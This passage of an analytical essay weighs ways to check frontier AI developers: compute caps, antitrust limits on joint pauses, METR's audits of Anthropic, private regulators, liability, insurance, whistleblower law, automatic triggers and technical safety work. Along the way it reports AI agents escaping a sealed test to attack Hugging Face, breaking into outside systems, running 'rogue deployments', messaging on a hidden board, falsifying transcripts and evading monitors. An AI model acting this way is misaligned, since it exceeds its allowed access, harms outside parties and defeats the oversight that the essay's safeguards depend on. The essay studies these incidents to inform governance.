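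Kaplan also argued that the limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. This can make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text. The objection is serious because this kind of training has worried developers. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had already slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety after their models misbehaved.

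The AI Futures Project favours caps on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure the abilities of AI systems, but they would still have to determine whether the chips were being used for research or to serve customers.

Competitors who jointly agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive isn't an automatic defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. There is some basis for being suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. An agreement among AI companies could likewise spare them from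 competing on safety.

The Justice Department could say that it didn't intend to challenge an AI agreement, but state attorneys general and customers could still sue. The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection by giving competitors a defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Congress could also pass an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. Either way, companies would need the government's permission to restrain themselves together.

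Companies could avoid a formal agreement by each announcing its own limit and publishing its results. That would be harder to challenge in court, but a company could drop its limit without breaking a promise to anyone. With or without a formal agreement, someone would also need to check the results. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed.

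### What METR could see, and who could act on it

METR, one of the two groups that assessed OpenAI's agents after the break-in, is the most experienced candidate for that job. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. It had published this conclusion by the end of June, and OpenAI's agents reached the open internet on 8 July. The warning was good, but no company had a legal duty to respond to it.

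In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its own models. The report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed that a gap in one of its misuse filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The reassurance therefore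 lasts only as long as the models don't improve much.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check the records behind it. That version included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

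Only Anthropic could act directly on the findings. METR can't stop a training run, and no American agency has statutory power to halt one because of a bad audit. Customers and investors could put pressure on the company, but a finding of low risk gives them little reason to. In May, METR (2026) had likewise agreed with an earlier Anthropic report's conclusion about automated research but found the report's evidence inadequate.

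Anthropic has since given auditors much better access. From 15 October, six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and the company had no veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said publishing this evidence could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable worry, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

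Access led to a more pointed finding in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish that view but, unlike a regulator, could not demand a response.

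*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close socially to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The last point is the hardest to answer. Bank supervisors also work inside the firms they oversee, but banks can't remove them.

Audits can help even without that authority, because preparing for one can lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

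Cotra's more basic objection is that auditors need a standard to check claims against, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She thinks outside groups have a valuable role, but companies first need to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop standards.

### Private regulators

Ball would go beyond voluntary audits by rewarding developers that accept private regulation, mainly with protection from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for harm). His plan draws on a 2023 paper by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

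| Step | What happens | What it needs from the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A commission licenses private regulators with technical skill and independence from industry | A legislature has to create the commission |
| 2 | A developer chooses a private regulator, which certifies it and audits it every year | Nothing directly |
| 3 | A certified developer gains protection from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models | A legislature grants the protection and courts apply it |
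| 4 | The commission periodically audits and relicenses the private regulators | Officials have to recognise poor work |
| 5 | A reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developer loses its protection | Courts are likely to decide disputed cases |
| 6 | A private regulator can withdraw protection from a developer that breaks its rules | Courts have to respect the decision |
| 7 | The commission can revoke a negligent private regulator's licence | Officials have to be willing to use the power |

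Only the second step happens without the state. Even in that step, a developer has a strong reason to join only if it fears losing in court. If judges rarely held developers responsible for misuse, the protection would matter little, and developers might choose not to join.

The seventh step is Ball's main defence against lax regulators. Revoking a regulator's licence would strip the protection from every developer that used it, so each developer would have a reason to avoid a regulator that let others behave badly. But if several of the largest developers shared a regulator, the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits. Ball intends revocation for serious misconduct, which leaves the commission without a strong response to ordinary sloppiness.

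The commission is exposed to politics. Ball suggests that its members include officials such as the head of the US testing centre, along with people chosen by Congress and the president. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss federal commissioners at will. The Supreme Court also held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress can't appoint officials who enforce federal law. A state could avoid both problems by creating its own commission, and Ball designed the plan so that private regulators could work across state lines.

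The plan still has an advantage over a single federal regulator, because once the commission has licensed several competent bodies, they could keep inspecting companies through a period of political neglect.

### Lawsuits, insurance and whistleblowers

Liability depends on courts but doesn't require a willing minister, because the victim starts the case. Ball thinks that if a model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers, its developer could and probably should face a claim. The protection he proposes wouldn't cover such an escape. Hugging Face could therefore argue that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care, whether or not any agency acted.

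Ball objects to holding AI developers liable when customers misuse their models. Nobody sues a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines, and a general-purpose AI model has even more possible uses. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, a Chinese AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If someone used Manus to cause harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target for an American lawsuit, even if its part was small.

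Lawsuits are also an inefficient way to compensate people. Ball reports that victims receive about half of the money awarded in American tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so judges seldom explain what a careful developer should have done.

Amodei takes nearly the opposite view from Ball, arguing that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from liability, but that liability isn't enough without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points because a developer's incentives don't match the public's.

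The gap between the damage a developer could cause and the damages it could pay is greatest for catastrophes. If an accident would do $5 trillion of damage and the developer is worth $1 trillion, the developer can lose at most a fifth of that amount. It would therefore have a financial reason to spend only about a fifth as much on prevention as the danger justifies. Liability could not be enforced at all after an accident that killed everyone.

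Insurance can turn the risk of a distant lawsuit into an annual premium, and an insurer can inspect a company before covering it. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine its customers' boilers decades before most American states had effective boiler laws. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which designs were dangerous, and nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes.

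Insurers can also leave the market. Ball notes that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, day-care providers and local governments unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to find it. Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power in 1957 by requiring insurance and limiting operators' liability. Power companies now also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. A comparable scheme for AI would need a statute, and limiting liability would weaken the incentive to prevent the worst accidents.

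Employees can raise the alarm before damage occurs, whereas lawsuits usually come afterward. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a serious danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. These employees can sue without waiting for the state to act. Other engineers have to rely on more general laws, which often protect people who report lawbreaking but not those who report dangerous conduct that is legal. Someone who saw OpenAI's agents using their improvised message board in May might have struggled to show that a few odd messages were evidence of a catastrophic risk.

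Journalists can partly replace an official recipient of employees' disclosures. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising not to criticise the company and risking the shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms within days. Publicity worked because the company could fix the problem easily and the public could understand it. Technical evidence about a secret model is harder to publish, and the employee may lack the right to disclose it.

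### Triggers that act automatically

An automatic trigger specifies the response in advance, so nobody has to find the will to act during a crisis. Mehta's July 2026 proposal takes this idea from bank regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital when they take more risk. The scheme would begin as a voluntary one for models that companies use internally, and it has two layers.

The first layer gets warnings to people who can respond. Company staff, outside researchers or government testers report a dangerous capability, a security breach or a sign that a model is evading control. A government clearinghouse sorts the reports by severity and checks whether the same problem appears at several companies. It then sends each report to the standing group for that kind of threat.

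In the second layer, three scores determine how many precautions a model needs. The first estimates how much damage the model could do if it went wrong:

damage score = *C* × *A* × *R*.

*C* is the effective computing power used in training. *A* measures how independently the model can act, and *R* measures how many systems and people it can reach. Both *A* and *R* range from 0 to 1. The second score counts hours of adversarial testing and gives more weight to independent testers with deep access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with only the public interface counts a fifth as much as an hour with full access. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers put it under pressure.

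Erratic behaviour, a high damage score or little testing would lead to stricter network isolation, fewer software tools, slower deployment and more audits. Requirements would also tighten when the whole industry advanced quickly and relax when it slowed. If a model crossed a danger threshold set in advance, controls could tighten immediately.

The Hugging Face break-in exposes a weakness in the first score. A model with *A* at 0.8 scores 0.4*C* when *R* is 0.5, but only 0.008*C*, one-fiftieth as much, in a sealed test where *R* is 0.01. OpenAI's research prototype was supposed to be in a sealed environment. Mehta partly addresses this by setting a minimum *R* for highly capable models and recalculating the score whenever a model's reach changes. But someone has to notice the change, and OpenAI took 12 days to connect its agents to the attack.

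Those who can set a trigger can usually suspend it, as in November 2003, when European finance ministers halted disciplinary proceedings against France and Germany for breaking the EU's limit on budget deficits. Mehta's scheme isn't fully automatic, since the clearinghouse would have to respond publicly when the industry sped up but could still decide how far to tighten the rules. He acknowledges that neither of the US agencies he has in mind can currently compel companies to report, and that a hostile government could misuse the system to coerce or spy on developers.

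Some triggers work under pressure. For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and they did so four times in March 2020. Everyone can see the index, the halt is short, and it affects all traders equally. A long pause imposed on one AI company because of a disputed test would have none of these advantages.

An automatic trigger is still useful when officials can override it, because it changes what happens if they do nothing. Under an ordinary law, a dangerous model keeps running if Congress is too divided to act. If the law tightened controls automatically, the controls would stay in place during the same deadlock, and anyone who wanted to lift them would have to do so openly.

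Developers can apply the same principle without government involvement. If software had automatically stopped any test whose agents reached the internet, OpenAI would not have had to rely on the judgement of its on-call staff. The software would also have stopped harmless runs, and a manager under pressure could have switched it off. Requiring two people from different teams to agree before a run is restarted would make that harder.

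### Whether technical safety work needs a state

Researchers can find better ways to control AI models, and companies can adopt them immediately, without a new law. Technical work therefore depends less on government action than any other measure in the table. But it protects the public only if every company that can build a dangerous model adopts the results.

Companies readily adopt safety techniques that also improve their products. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, which grew partly out of safety research, made chatbots far more useful, so developers across the industry adopted it without being required to. Companies have less reason to adopt a technique that makes a model slower or less capable. Human monitoring of a model's written reasoning, for example, may become a handicap if competitors build faster models that reason without writing.

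The three-point seat belt shows that even a free and effective technique may spread slowly. Volvo introduced it in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent. American federal rules required shoulder belts in the front outer seats of most new cars from 1968, but many drivers didn't wear them until states passed laws in the 1980s.

Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practice, through what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. Because specialists are scarce, this could put real pressure on companies. But the evidence is his own account, and Mowshowitz points out that job candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Amodei also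 says the strategy works best for the leading company. This gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead, which speeds up the race it wants to slow.

He doesn't claim this is enough. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, and he now wants legislation. Without government action, technical work is most valuable when it reduces the time or money that safety requires. A company in a close race may reject a precaution that delays it by two months but accept one that delays it by two days.

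### Combining measures that can fail together

None of these measures is strong enough to rely on alone, but several weak ones could protect the public fairly well if they failed for different reasons. Suppose four measures each have a 30% chance of preventing a particular accident. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Now suppose all four depend on the same conditions, which are good a quarter of the time. Each measure has a 90% chance of working when conditions are good and a 10% chance otherwise. Each still averages 30%, but the chance that at least one works falls to 51%.

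The best combination therefore uses measures that rely on different people. A software trigger can stop a test when staff misjudge an alert, and a protected employee can speak out when managers switch the trigger off. Embedded auditors may find what employees missed, and a victim can sue when the company ignores all of these safeguards. None of these measures requires a president to act first.

These measures share several weaknesses. A more intense race would make companies less willing to keep their commitments, agree to shared limits or adopt expensive techniques. A single federal statute could shield developers from lawsuits and override state protections for whistleblowers. Auditors, insurers and private regulators would probably rely on the same immature tests, and often on the company's own records. If AI agents falsified their transcripts, as some did in July, and nobody noticed,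 the same false record could satisfy the auditor, lower the insurance premium and keep the trigger from firing.
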